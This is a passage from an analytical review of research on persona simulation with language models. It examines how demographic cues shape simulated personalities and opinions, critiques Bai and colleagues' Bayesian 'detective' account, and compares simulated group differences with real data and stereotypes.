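In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied how prompts present demographic facts. They gave five open models 15 combinations of race and gender and asked for self-descriptions and social media bios. For eight of the groups, they also asked for answers to opinion surveys. The prompts used an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category with its value ("a person of gender female") or just a name ("Ms. Garcia"). They also varied in whether they assigned the role directly, asked the model to think of such a person, or presented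 the facts as answers in an interview.

Names and the interview format produced less stereotyped and more varied self-descriptions. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, one model wrote 99% of the self-descriptions in another language, but it wrote none that way when the same label appeared in an interview. The format made only a modest difference to the survey answers.

Two studies from January 2026 compare more kinds of cue, but in both the model is an assistant and the cue is about the user it is helping. Neither study measures personality or asks the model to play a person. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models whether a user with certain symptoms should seek medical care, what starting salary the user should ask for, and whether an employer or someone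 else had broken the law. They signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, through a first name, earlier chats or an explicit label. To signal race, they also rewrote the question in African American English.

For each question, they calculated how much a cue shifted the answer compared with no cue, and then correlated these shifts. The shifts correlated at about 0.66 between different cues for the same racial group, but at about 0.98 between different groups given the same kind of cue. A typically Black name therefore changed the answers in much the same way as a typically white one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got higher salaries or more "yes" answers than white users with at least one cue, and lower salaries or fewer "yes" answers with another.

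One reason is that models often don't connect a name or a way of speaking with a group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9–36% from a name (depending on the list of names), and less than 2% from earlier chats.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested age as well as gender and race, with seven models and six types of cue. The tasks included medical, legal and salary advice, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, spotting false medical claims and writing about political issues. Answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Tonneau and colleagues, because the correlations are between the answers themselves, not between shifts from a baseline. Some questions get a "yes" whoever asks them, and that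 alone produces a high correlation, just as the within-person correlation is high because most people are more agreeable than neurotic.

Weeber and colleagues found that differences between groups depended heavily on the choice of cue. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant group differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and demographic variable. A name in the system prompt, the background instructions the model receives before the conversation, did so in only one.

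Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found a similar gap between apparent and real consistency when a model does play a person. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time and recorded how far a small open model shifted between two possible answers. They then estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's influence, and checked whether these estimates held when they reworded the prompt. The estimates for the old and new wordings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but mostly because of changes that all the attributes shared. Once the researchers removed these shared changes, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. It fell less when they changed only the worked examples in the prompt.

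A persona prompt for the accountant states his age, gender and job and tells the model to answer as him, so the model is unlikely to miss these facts. The greater risk is that it gives them too much weight. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and advised them to see a doctor more often, but only when the prompt stated their age outright.

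## Does the model reason like a detective working from clues?

Bai and colleagues compare a model given a sparse profile to an experienced detective who knows a suspect's age, gender and occupation. In their comparison, the detective uses years of dealing with people to infer plausible details of the suspect's life, and then his character. In place of experience, the model has what they call a world model, meaning the probabilities, learned from training text, that facts about people occur together. A real detective, however, should be wary of inferring much from knowing only that a suspect is a 45-year-old male accountant.

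### The two steps as formulas

Here θ stands for a person's trait scores, *s* for the sparse profile and *d* for a detailed one. P(θ | *s*) is the probability of each set of scores for someone who fits the sparse profile. In the detective's first step, the model draws a detailed life from P(*d* | *s*), the distribution of lives such a person might lead, so each draw produces a different person. In the second, it draws trait scores from P(θ | *d*). For the accountant, the first draw might produce a divorced man who coaches a youth football team, and the second might give him 3.8 for extraversion.

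In this Bayesian account, the model starts with probabilities based on how common things are and revises them as it receives facts. Bai and colleagues treat their 300 questionnaires per profile as draws from the resulting distribution, which they describe as "provably more concentrated" for a detailed profile than for a sparse one.

The researchers take the detective comparison more literally in some places than in others. They call it a metaphor, and they say that the Bayesian account helped to explain an experimental set-up they already had. They also concede that the first step may be more than the model can manage. Yet they call their results "strong evidence" that the model has internalised knowledge of human traits. In the runs with cut-down profiles, the model went straight from the facts to the questionnaire. It may have worked out a life for the character first, but it didn't write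 one down.

### The best evidence for the comparison

The second step has good support. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, models were given 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 Big Five statements. From each person's answers, the models predicted how that person had answered nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and risk.

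The researchers calculated how strongly the scales correlated with one another in the real answers and in the predicted ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the real correlations explained 92% of the variation in the predicted correlations. For a baseline that matched statements by similarity of meaning, the figure was only 52%, so shared wording can't account for the result.

The models' written reasoning looks a lot like a detective's. They first turned the 20 answers into a character sketch, such as someone "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative", and then used the sketch to answer the new questions. Written reasoning can be a justification added afterwards, so the researchers also gave models the sketch without the answers behind it. The pattern of correlations stayed almost the same. However, every model predicted individuals better from the original answers than from the sketch alone, and predictions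 were best with both. The sketch therefore falls slightly short of the abstract's comparison to a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant in the data.

The models also relied on the right traits. Other models read the reasoning and marked which of the 20 statements each prediction used. When these marks were added up by trait, the resulting weights correlated at 0.98 with those of a statistical model trained on the real answers. For single statements the correlation was only 0.21, so the models used neuroticism to predict anxiety but were poor at identifying which neuroticism statements matter most.

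All of this is inference about a person from other facts about them, but the models started with personality test results, which a detective could not deduce from someone's age and job. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measured how well simulated people reproduced the correlations between the Big Five and other scales. The real and simulated patterns correlated at about 0.97 when the simulations had answers closely related to the ones they were predicting, but at between 0.55 and 0.72 when they had only demographics.

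The 92% also refers to relations between scales across the whole group, so a model could get those right and still misjudge many of the 816 individuals.

Another result in the same study fits the detective comparison less well. The models exaggerated the relations between traits. When one real correlation was 0.10 higher than another, the gap in Gemini's predictions was about 0.14. The researchers suggest that the models filter out noise in human answers, such as lapses of attention. Consistent with this, correlations were stronger among the 309 more attentive participants, and adding random noise to a model's predictions reduced its exaggeration.

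Noise probably explains some of it, but I doubt it explains everything.

The attentive group's correlations were only 8% stronger than the full sample's. The human scales had an average reliability of 0.75, and by the standard formula, even perfect measurement would strengthen the correlations between them by only about a third. The correlations between the predicted scales were exaggerated by 41%, which is more than better measurement would explain. A model that infers both anxiety and stress from one general picture of a worrier will also make the two more closely related than they are in people, whose stress also depends on their health and their boss.

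The detective's first step has much weaker support. Li and colleagues call generating personas reliably a critical challenge, partly because real data on people's lives are scattered across separate datasets. Without records that join someone's job to their habits and history, it is hard to check invented lives against P(*d* | *s*). The population results of Bai and colleagues also suggest that the first step is the weak one. Their simulated age trends were about three times closer to the human ones when the profiles described characters from literature than when the model had expanded census records itself.

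### Does more detail always narrow the distribution?

The claim that detailed profiles are "provably more concentrated" resembles a real theorem, the law of total variance. For a single trait, and a detailed profile that includes the sparse facts, it states:

Var(θ | *s*) = E[Var(θ | *d*)] + Var(E[θ | *d*])

The left side is the variance among everyone who fits the sparse profile. The first term on the right is the average variance that remains once the details are known. The last term is the variance between the averages of the detailed profiles. It can't be negative, so details reduce the variance on average.

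A particular detail can still increase the variance. Suppose that 80% of accountants have no unusual hobby, and that their extraversion averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 20% act in amateur theatre. Their extraversion averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, because the stage attracts both outgoing people and shy people who like having a script. The variance among all accountants is 0.56. Learning whether an accountant acts reduces it to 0.40 on average, but learning that an accountant does act raises it to 1, so a detective who discovers this should become less sure of that accountant's extraversion.

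The theorem also assumes that all the probabilities are consistent with each other. By the law of total probability, averaging P(θ | *d*) over all the lives the model might invent must give P(θ | *s*). *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) describes a related condition, that a Bayesian system's predictions stay the same on average when it fills in missing data with its own predictions.

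Nothing forces a language model to meet such conditions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a proposed system whose training penalises disagreement between direct and two-step answers, and notes that current frontier models receive no such training. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested models on medical predictions by asking for the probability that a patient had a condition, both directly and broken down by another variable. The two answers should have agreed, but the gap was typically well above the study's baseline, and no model was consistently the best.

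Bai and colleagues can't check this with their data because they tested only one detailed version of each sparse profile. But if the people the model writes from the same facts have very different average scores, the runs from the sparse profile should be at least as spread out as those averages.

### Three hundred runs are not three hundred people

If the runs are draws from P(θ | *s*), two sparse profiles should be about as hard to tell apart as the real groups they describe. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores and their average trait profiles are *D* standard deviations apart, the best dividing line runs halfway between those averages. It misplaces everyone who lies more than *D*/2 standard deviations from their own group's average in the direction of the other group. The share misplaced determines the adjusted Rand index.

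| Distance *D* | Share misplaced | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 4.5 | 1% | 0.95 |

Real men and women are about 0.70 apart. Visual artists and accounting clerks, who are near opposite ends of the Estonian data on openness, are about 1.26 apart on that trait, which would give an index of roughly 0.22. Four of the five pairs of cut-down profiles scored 0.95 or more, which requires a distance of at least about 4.5, and no known difference between groups defined by age, gender and occupation is close to that large. The simulated personalities therefore imply far more certainty about people who fit the profiles than the profiles justify.

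If the 300 runs instead represent one young man answering 300 times, the variation among them is unrelated to P(θ | *s*), and the Bayesian formulas no longer describe the experiment.

The scatter is a poor stand-in for differences between people. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Bai and colleagues left it at 0.7. Differences between real accountants don't depend on such a setting. The scatter also shrinks as the questionnaire gets longer. Each trait score averages 24 answers, so if the random variation in each answer were independent, the average would vary only about a fifth as much as a single answer. Differences between people don't average out this way, because an extravert tends to answer all 24 statements like an extravert. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) also warns against treating a model's sampling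 noise as individual differences.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When it played the same survey respondent 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of persona-question pairs. In a family of open models, the problem grew at each stage of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

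However, the same GPT-4o could describe the 70–30 split correctly when asked for the whole distribution at once. It also did better on real surveys that way. Its description of the public's answers was about twice as close to the truth as the pooled answers of 100 personas. So a model may know that accountants vary and still play the same accountant every time. (The descriptions covered the whole population, so they don't show whether the model knows how people with one particular profile vary.)

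Writing many different lives for the accountant instead of rerunning one, as the two-step account suggests, may not be enough. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared populations of personas from eight models with real people on three tasks. None of the populations matched the human range, and generating more personas with the same model did not fix this.

### A judge who leans too hard on the cues

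*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) instead describes the language model as a judge, using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. A judge can't observe a trait directly, such as a man's extraversion, and has to estimate it from cues, such as his job. Each cue has a validity, which is how closely it is related to the trait in reality, and a utilisation, which is how heavily the judge relies on it. If accountants are barely quieter than other people, the job has low validity, but a judge who makes every accountant an introvert is giving it high utilisation.

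Both accounts have the model working from cues, as a detective does, but they differ over what an answer represents. Bai and colleagues treat it as the answer of one of the many different people who fit the profile, while Suchecki and Florès treat it as the model's version of the typical answer for that profile, which is much the same each time.

The researchers tested this on 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. For each person, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a description with 31 attributes: the country, nine facts about the person's circumstances, and 21 statements of personal values. The models then answered 15 questions that the person had also answered, about topics such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

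Next, they measured how much of the variation in the answers the 31 attributes could predict. The table gives each figure as a share of the variance in the real people's answers. The second and third rows, which are not from the study, show what two ideal simulations would score. One draws a random person with the right profile, and the other always gives the exact conditional mean.

| Source of answers | Explained by the profile | Unexplained | Total variance |
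|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Ideal random draw | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Ideal best guess | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this pattern over-determination, meaning that the profile determines the simulated answer far more strongly than it determines the answers of real people with that profile. This is different from simulated people being too alike. On whether most people can be trusted, the profile explained more variance in Gemini's answers than the real answers had in total.

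The table also shows that the models' answers varied too much with the profile to be a good detective's best guesses. A detective asked for a single answer might reasonably give a best guess, and those guesses would vary less than real people do. They would vary only as much as the evidence justified, which here is 0.192. The models' answers varied two to three times as much.

The models' answers partly followed the real differences between profiles. They correlated with the estimated conditional mean at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the real people's own answers. Exceeding the human figure is not impressive, because a rule that always gave the correct average for each profile would score 1. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person described, whereas a regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 from the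 same attributes.

Those low individual correlations are about what we would expect if the models had no information about the person beyond the profile. A model's correlation with the individual would then be roughly 0.44 times its correlation with the conditional mean, which gives 0.26 and 0.24.

The models also gave more weight than they should have to cues that were close in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the value placed on nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 25% in people's. The best predictor of people's answers was their country. When the researchers removed the three most influential attributes for each question, the variance explained by the profile fell by about half. The answers became more uniform on average, and the model relied more heavily on some of the remaining cues. The answers showed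 no sign of the doubt that a careful judge would have after losing the best evidence.

Asking the model again didn't produce the missing variety. GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that their profiles didn't explain.

This study is better evidence about how models use profiles than about personality, because it measured attitudes and its personas included far more than age, gender and occupation. The 21 values in each persona often came close to stating the answer, and they accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in both models' answers. Every prompt listed the attributes in the same order, with the values last, which may have increased the values' influence. The nine facts about people's circumstances are closer to a sparse profile, although they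 included a person's main activity, such as paid work or retirement, rather than their occupation. These facts explained 0.059 of the variance in real people's answers, 0.081 in GPT-5-mini's and 0.221 in Gemini's, so GPT-5-mini slightly exaggerated their influence and Gemini greatly exaggerated it.

### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

To separate the two accounts, researchers would need real trait scores for people whose age, gender and occupation are known, as in the Estonian study. For each profile, they could collect three sets of simulated scores from the same model. For the first, the model would describe the distribution of scores among people who fit the profile. For the second, it would play such a person several hundred times. For the third, it would write several hundred different lives that fit the profile and answer once for each. The researchers could then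 repeat everything without the occupation.

| Measurement | If the model samples like a Bayesian detective | If it judges from over-weighted cues |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated runs | Nearly as wide as in the whole population | Much narrower |
| Separation of men from women | Index of about 0.07 | Index far higher |
| Direct answers and answers through invented lives | Same distribution | Probably different distributions |
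| Effect of deleting the occupation | Average of the results for all occupations, weighted by how common they are | Age or gender takes over, and the answers stay as firm |

The model's descriptions would help explain a failure. If they matched the real distributions but the role-played answers did not, the model would have a detective's knowledge of people but fail to use it when role-playing. If the descriptions were also too narrow, the overconfidence would come from what the model had learned about accountants.

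## Do simulated groups differ as real groups do, or as stereotypes say?

A model that gives every accountant nearly the same personality could still get the differences between accountants and actors right. Researchers test this by comparing the average scores of simulated groups with those of real groups.

A simulation can get the direction or size of a group difference wrong, or the spread of scores within a group. Real women report about half a standard deviation more neuroticism than men. The direction is wrong if the simulated men are more neurotic than the women, and the size is wrong if the women are two standard deviations more neurotic than the men. If all the simulated women have nearly the same score, the spread is wrong even if their average is correct. A simulation can also score everyone too high or too low, which may leave the differences between groups intact.

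People's stereotypes usually get the direction right, so a simulation that relies on them should mostly go wrong in size and spread.

### Personality and age

For their population test, Bai and colleagues drew 600 records from an old US census data set. DeepSeek expanded each record into a full profile and answered the 120 statements as that person. The researchers plotted the average score on each trait against age, next to the scores of 600 real people. They chose age because they regard its effects as stable across populations, but openness rises with age in some real samples and falls in others.

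The simulated people were too agreeable, too conscientious and not neurotic enough. Bai and colleagues call this an "overly positive" bias and suspect it comes from alignment training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people approve of.

The age differences were wrong too. Extraversion and openness fell much too steeply with age, which resembles the exaggerated age stereotypes in the 26-country survey. Neuroticism declines with age in real people but hardly changed in the simulation, probably because the positivity bias had already made scores very low at 25, leaving them little room to fall.

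Bai and colleagues tried three other versions, each with 600 simulated people:

- **Honest answers:** the model kept the same profiles, but the prompt told it not to appear "perfect, overly positive, or idealized".
- **Novelist:** the model wrote each person as a character in a story of at least 2,000 words, with memories, goals and fears.
- **Literary characters:** the researchers took characters from published fiction out of Wikidata, a public database, and used those as the profiles.

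The table gives the distance between the simulated and human age curves for each version.

| Version | Neurot. | Extrav. | Open. | Agree. | Consc. | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 32.23 | 21.05 | 28.74 | 34.48 | 37.92 | 70.25 |
| Honest answers | 26.50 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 29.16 | 30.50 | 63.45 |
| Novelist | 9.98 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 27.55 | 25.95 | 51.21 |
| Literary characters | 4.85 | 13.77 | 11.07 | 13.23 | 7.28 | 23.75 |

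The overall distance is the square root of the sum of the five squared distances. These distances are only useful for comparing the versions with each other. Two samples of 600 real people would also lie some distance apart, and without knowing that distance it is hard to say how good 23.75 is. The curves also contain only averages, so a simulation in which all 45-year-olds were identical could match them exactly.

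### The proposed scaling law

Bai and colleagues propose a scaling law based on the falling totals, in which a simulated population comes closer to a real one as its profiles become more detailed and realistic. In machine learning, a scaling law normally relates performance to a measured quantity, such as the number of parameters in a model, across many values of that quantity. But this study compares only four versions, which differ in much more than detail, and it doesn't measure how detailed each one is.

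The honest-answers version used the same profiles as the basic one, so the first improvement, from 70.25 to 63.45, came entirely from the instruction.

With the novelist version, the distance for neuroticism fell from 26.50 to 9.98. That version added detail, but it also changed the kind of person described. Characters in stories need problems, and one written to have fears will probably be more neurotic than one written from a census record, however long the description is. A short profile that mentioned a few worries might have reduced the distance as much.

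Using literary characters changed both the people being simulated and the profiles describing them. The profiles came from Wikidata, which stores mostly short, structured facts, so they may well have been shorter than the 2,000-word stories. If a profile named a famous character, the model could also draw on what it had learned about the book.

It is also unclear why fictional characters should have the same average personality as the public. Fiction has many villains and unhappy people, so the best result in the table may come from two errors cancelling out, with these characters' traits offsetting the model's tendency to make everyone pleasant.

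The overall distance also doesn't show that extraversion got worse twice. Its distance from the human curve grew from 21.05 in the basic version to 24.39 and then to 30.80 in the novelist version, 46% more than in the basic one. The paper nevertheless describes extraversion as "significantly corrected" in the novelist version. Openness also got slightly worse in the honest-answers version.

None of the four versions used only age, gender and occupation, so the experiment can't show whether expanding the census records helped or harmed the simulation. Bai and colleagues worry about "double bias", which suggests the expansion could have harmed it. A fairer test would start with long interviews of real people, cut each one down to several lengths, and compare the simulated scores at each length with those people's own.

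### Gender and field of study

*How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues, 2025) simulated a real sample of 826 Spanish university students (655 women and 171 men, with an average age of about 19). GPT-4o wrote a description of each student from an age and a gender, then answered Eysenck's 24 yes-or-no questions as that student, in six languages. The questions form four scales, each scored from 0 to 6.

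The table shows the results for neuroticism. The last column gives each gap divided by the spread of scores in that sample, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Sample | Men | Women | Gap in points | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 2.06 | 2.64 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Simulated, Spanish | 2.61 | 3.46 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Simulated, English | 2.19 | 3.31 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
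| Simulated, Slovak | 1.89 | 3.08 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| Simulated, Portuguese | 2.13 | 2.84 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Simulated, Hebrew | 2.05 | 2.81 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Simulated, Turkish | 1.71 | 2.29 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The simulated gap is in the right direction in every language. In Spanish, the real students' language, it is somewhat too large in points but close to the real one in standard deviations. GPT-4o also produced no gender difference in extraversion, and the real students had none either.

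The overall levels were much less accurate. The real students averaged 4.56 on extraversion, while those simulated in Spanish averaged 2.21. The simulated students were also more neurotic than the real ones, whereas Bai and colleagues' simulated population was less neurotic than real people. So the positivity bias doesn't hold for every trait in every model.

The lie scale asks questions such as "Do you always practice what you preach?" Real women claimed more virtues than real men on this scale, but nearly all the simulated students claimed nearly every virtue, and the gender difference disappeared. The Spanish version scores the scale in the opposite direction from the others. With its scores reversed to match, the real students averaged 2.7 out of 6 and the simulated ones 5.4. In the other five languages, the simulated students averaged between 5.8 and 6.

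The simulated students varied too much in extraversion, which is unusual. Their scores had a standard deviation of 2.67, compared with 1.83 for the real students. The simulated students averaged 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the largest possible standard deviation with that average is √(2.21 × 3.79), or 2.89, which requires every student to score either 0 or 6. GPT-4o came close to that limit because it made most students either thoroughly shy or thoroughly outgoing.

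The simulated students' personalities depended heavily on what they studied. In Spanish, business students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, while art and design students averaged 0.69. The art and design students also averaged 5.86 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of only 0.41, so almost all 80 of them gave the most anxious answer to nearly every neuroticism question.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that research on real students has also found higher neuroticism in the arts, so the direction is probably right, but the size of the simulated differences is hard to believe. Based on the published averages, the five fields account for about 23% of the variance in simulated extraversion and 22% in neuroticism. In the Estonian data, 263 occupations accounted for 4% and 3%. Fields of study are not occupations, and the researchers had no real students' scores by field, but it would be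 surprising if real differences between fields were several times larger than those between occupations. The simulated art students are also too alike, with nearly identical scores.

The exaggeration may have started in the descriptions GPT-4o wrote, since it also chose the field. A description that makes an art student sensitive and withdrawn already determines most of the questionnaire answers.

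Changing the language of the questionnaire moved some scores more than gender did. The same 826 simulated students averaged 0.39 on psychoticism in Hebrew and 2.11 in Slovak. The real men and women differed by about 0.21. (The paper appears to have swapped the real women's average with its standard deviation; this figure assumes an average of 1.67, which fits the total for the whole sample.)

### Opinions and economic preferences

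The *SimBench* tests ask 45 models for something simpler than playing a person: the percentage of a group that would choose each answer.

A perfect prediction scores 100, and splitting the answers evenly between the options scores 0. Suppose that 70% of a group agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees. An even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is off by 10, so it has closed half the gap and scores 50. (The benchmark itself divides by the average gap in each data set, which avoids dividing by zero when people really are evenly split.)

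Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. Larger models generally did better. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that detailed profiles matter more than model size, but they tested only one model. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference.

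*SimBench* tests the 50 Big Five statements only for all the volunteers together, so it can't show whether simulated men and women, or young and old people, differ as real ones do. After adjustment for the choice of model and for how much people disagreed, these statements had the second-smallest error of the 20 data sets. That doesn't necessarily show insight into personality, because if people's answers are spread widely over the five options, predicting an even split would also come close.

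For particular groups, the benchmark uses five large opinion surveys and picks the questions on which groups differ most. It compares a model's score for a group with its score on the same question for the general population. All five leading models scored lower for groups, by 1.2 points when groups were defined by gender, 1.5 by age, 3.0 by employment status and 9.9 by how religious people are.

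These losses don't show what kind of mistake the models made, because a model loses points whether it exaggerates the difference between men and women or ignores it. The loss for gender may also be small because men and women disagree less about such questions than devout and non-religious people do.

*SimBench* also found the positivity bias in predictions about whole groups. One data set records how real people responded to statements about manipulation, such as advice to hide the real reasons for one's actions unless there is something to gain from revealing them. Even the best models often predicted these responses less accurately than a guess that divided people evenly among the answer options. The same was true for belief in conspiracies.

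A virtual version of the Global Preference Survey comes closer to testing a sparse profile. The original survey measured six preferences, including patience and willingness to take risks, in about 80,000 people in 76 countries. In the virtual version, seven models answered as roughly 70,000 of these people, using each person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills.

Within one country, a model could tell people apart only by age, gender, region and self-rated skills. If its answers correlate positively with the real ones there, those facts have moved its answers in broadly the right direction. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over eight runs. (GPT-4o mini took part twice, once in local languages and once in English.)

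| Preference | Share of countries with a positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 99% |
| Patience | 97% |
| Altruism | 93% |
| Willingness to punish unfairness | 85% |
| Willingness to return favours | 83% |
| Trust | 51% |

The models got the direction right almost everywhere for risk and patience. For trust, they did no better than chance overall, but the models differed widely. GPT-3.5 had a positive correlation in 85% of countries, and the newer GPT-4o in only 22%. GPT-4o had apparently learned a pattern that is reversed in most countries, rather than no pattern at all. Language mattered here too. GPT-4o mini got the direction right in 84% of countries when it answered in local languages and in 36% when it answered in English.

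These figures measure only the direction of each correlation. A correlation barely above zero counts as much as a strong one, so the models could have greatly exaggerated the effect of age on risk-taking and still reached 99%.

### Minority groups with less variety

Lutz and colleagues had models describe themselves as people of different races and genders. They counted the words that appeared significantly more often in a group's descriptions than in those of white or male personas, and measured how much the descriptions within a group differed in meaning.

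Non-binary personas generally had the most distinctive vocabulary and the least variety, while descriptions of men were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had more distinctive vocabulary and less variety than those of other racial groups. The models thus made these minorities more different from the supposed norm and made members of each group more alike.

This looks like an error of size and spread, but both measurements compare simulated groups only with other simulated groups, so we can't tell from them how much real non-binary people's self-descriptions vary. Lutz and colleagues argue that self-descriptions shouldn't differ much between groups, because there is little evidence that real people describe themselves differently based on race and gender alone. They do expect groups to answer opinion surveys differently, and for those they compare the models with real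 data.

*SimBench* suggests that simulated groups lack variety partly because instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models favour a single answer. It compares 13 models before and after tuning. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but the benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions tuning made predictions worse.

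The two studies disagree about which models simulate people best. OLMo-2-7B, the smallest model Lutz and colleagues tested, did best in their study but has the lowest score of all 45 models on *SimBench*. The difference may come from the method. Lutz and colleagues read opinions from the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, whereas *SimBench* asks tuned models to state percentages. But a model whose answers vary little with demographics would also stereotype people less and predict group differences less accurately, which could explain the disagreement too.

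### From traits back to groups

Amidei and colleagues tested the reverse inference, from questionnaire answers to personal characteristics. They gave five models the English questionnaires completed by GPT-4o's 826 simulated students, without the students' descriptions, and asked for a portrait of each person, including gender, race and politics. They repeated this after changing the answers to give everyone the highest possible neuroticism, and again with the highest possible psychoticism.

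| Model | Women, original answers | Women, highest neuroticism | Non-binary, original answers | Non-binary, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 98% | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 30% | 29% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The students in the original simulation were 79% women. Given the same questionnaires, the five models' estimates of the share of women ranged from 0% to 91%. Four of the models also labelled at least 88% of the people white, and three of those labelled at least 98% white. A personality questionnaire contains little information about race, so a careful judge's guesses would stay close to the make-up of the population. The models may have chosen the most likely option for each person. Even a well-informed judge who did that 826 times would produce a population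 with almost no minorities.

The neuroticism experiment allows a rough check on the size of the effect. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and women's average is *d* standard deviations higher, then raising a person's score by *z* standard deviations should multiply the odds that the person is a woman by *e*^(*dz*). The change raised neuroticism by an average of about 1.6 of the real students' standard deviations. The gender gap was 0.32 standard deviations in those students and 0.48 in the 26-country study, so the odds should rise by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.1.

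The ratio of women to men rose by a factor of 1.7 for GPT-4o and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, both close to what the real difference justifies. It hardly changed for GPT-3.5. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose by a factor of over 30, from about 10 women for every man to more than 300. The three clear increases were in the right direction, but Claude's would be justified only if the difference were nearly conclusive, and the real difference is modest.

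The psychoticism results have no such basis in fact. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as pathological, since the scale is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The scale also covers disregard for convention, which may explain the results instead. Either way, the effect is too large for any plausible real difference to justify. Suppose that 1% of people were non-binary and that they averaged a full standard deviation higher on psychoticism than others. Someone three standard deviations above the general average would then have about an 11% chance of being non-binary, compared with Claude's figure of 97%.

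### When is a group difference a bias?

A model that portrays groups differently can be defended if the differences are real. Women report more neuroticism than men on average, so a developer who trained a model to give them equal averages, to avoid the appearance of bias, would make its simulations less accurate.

This defence works for GPT-4o's gender gap in neuroticism, but it is more limited than it seems. A simulation must also match the size of the real difference and the variety within each group. Artists are more neurotic than average, but that doesn't justify simulating 80 art students who nearly all score at the top of the scale. The difference must also hold for the people the simulation is meant to represent, and a pattern found in American adults may not hold for Spanish students.

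Whether the defence succeeds is usually a question that data could answer, though in several cases nobody has yet made the comparison.

| Simulated difference | The defence succeeds if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness fall steeply with age | Real declines are as steep | Scores by age from several samples, recruited in different ways |
| Art students are almost all highly neurotic | Real art students rarely score low | Spanish students' Eysenck scores, sorted by field |
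| Trust varies with people's circumstances as GPT-4o predicts | Real trust varies the same way | Available from the Global Preference Survey; the defence fails in most countries |
| Up to 10.5% of Hispanic personas' texts are not in English | Real Hispanic Americans switch as often | Their replies to the same English prompts |
| Non-binary people describe themselves in similar ways | Real non-binary people do too | Self-descriptions by real people, compared using the same measures |
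| Very unconventional people are mostly non-binary | Most real people with such scores are | Questionnaires from a large sample that records gender identity |

A model that reproduces a real group difference may have learned how the groups differ or only what people believe about them. Testing neuroticism can't show which, because the real difference and the stereotype are in the same direction. The test has to use traits on which popular beliefs are wrong, such as interest in ideas and orderliness in the 26-country study of gender stereotypes.

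That study and the questionnaire that Bai and colleagues used both cover thirty narrow traits. Researchers could have a model answer the questionnaire as many different men and women, calculate the gender difference on each trait the two questionnaires share, and check whether the results are closer to the real differences or to the ones people believe exist. If the simulated women scored as more interested in ideas and far more orderly than the simulated men, the model would be repeating the stereotype.

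## Can a model tell what a particular person is like from demographics alone?

A simulation that matched every group average could still describe individuals badly. Testing it on individuals requires comparing real people's own questionnaire answers with a simulation of each person.

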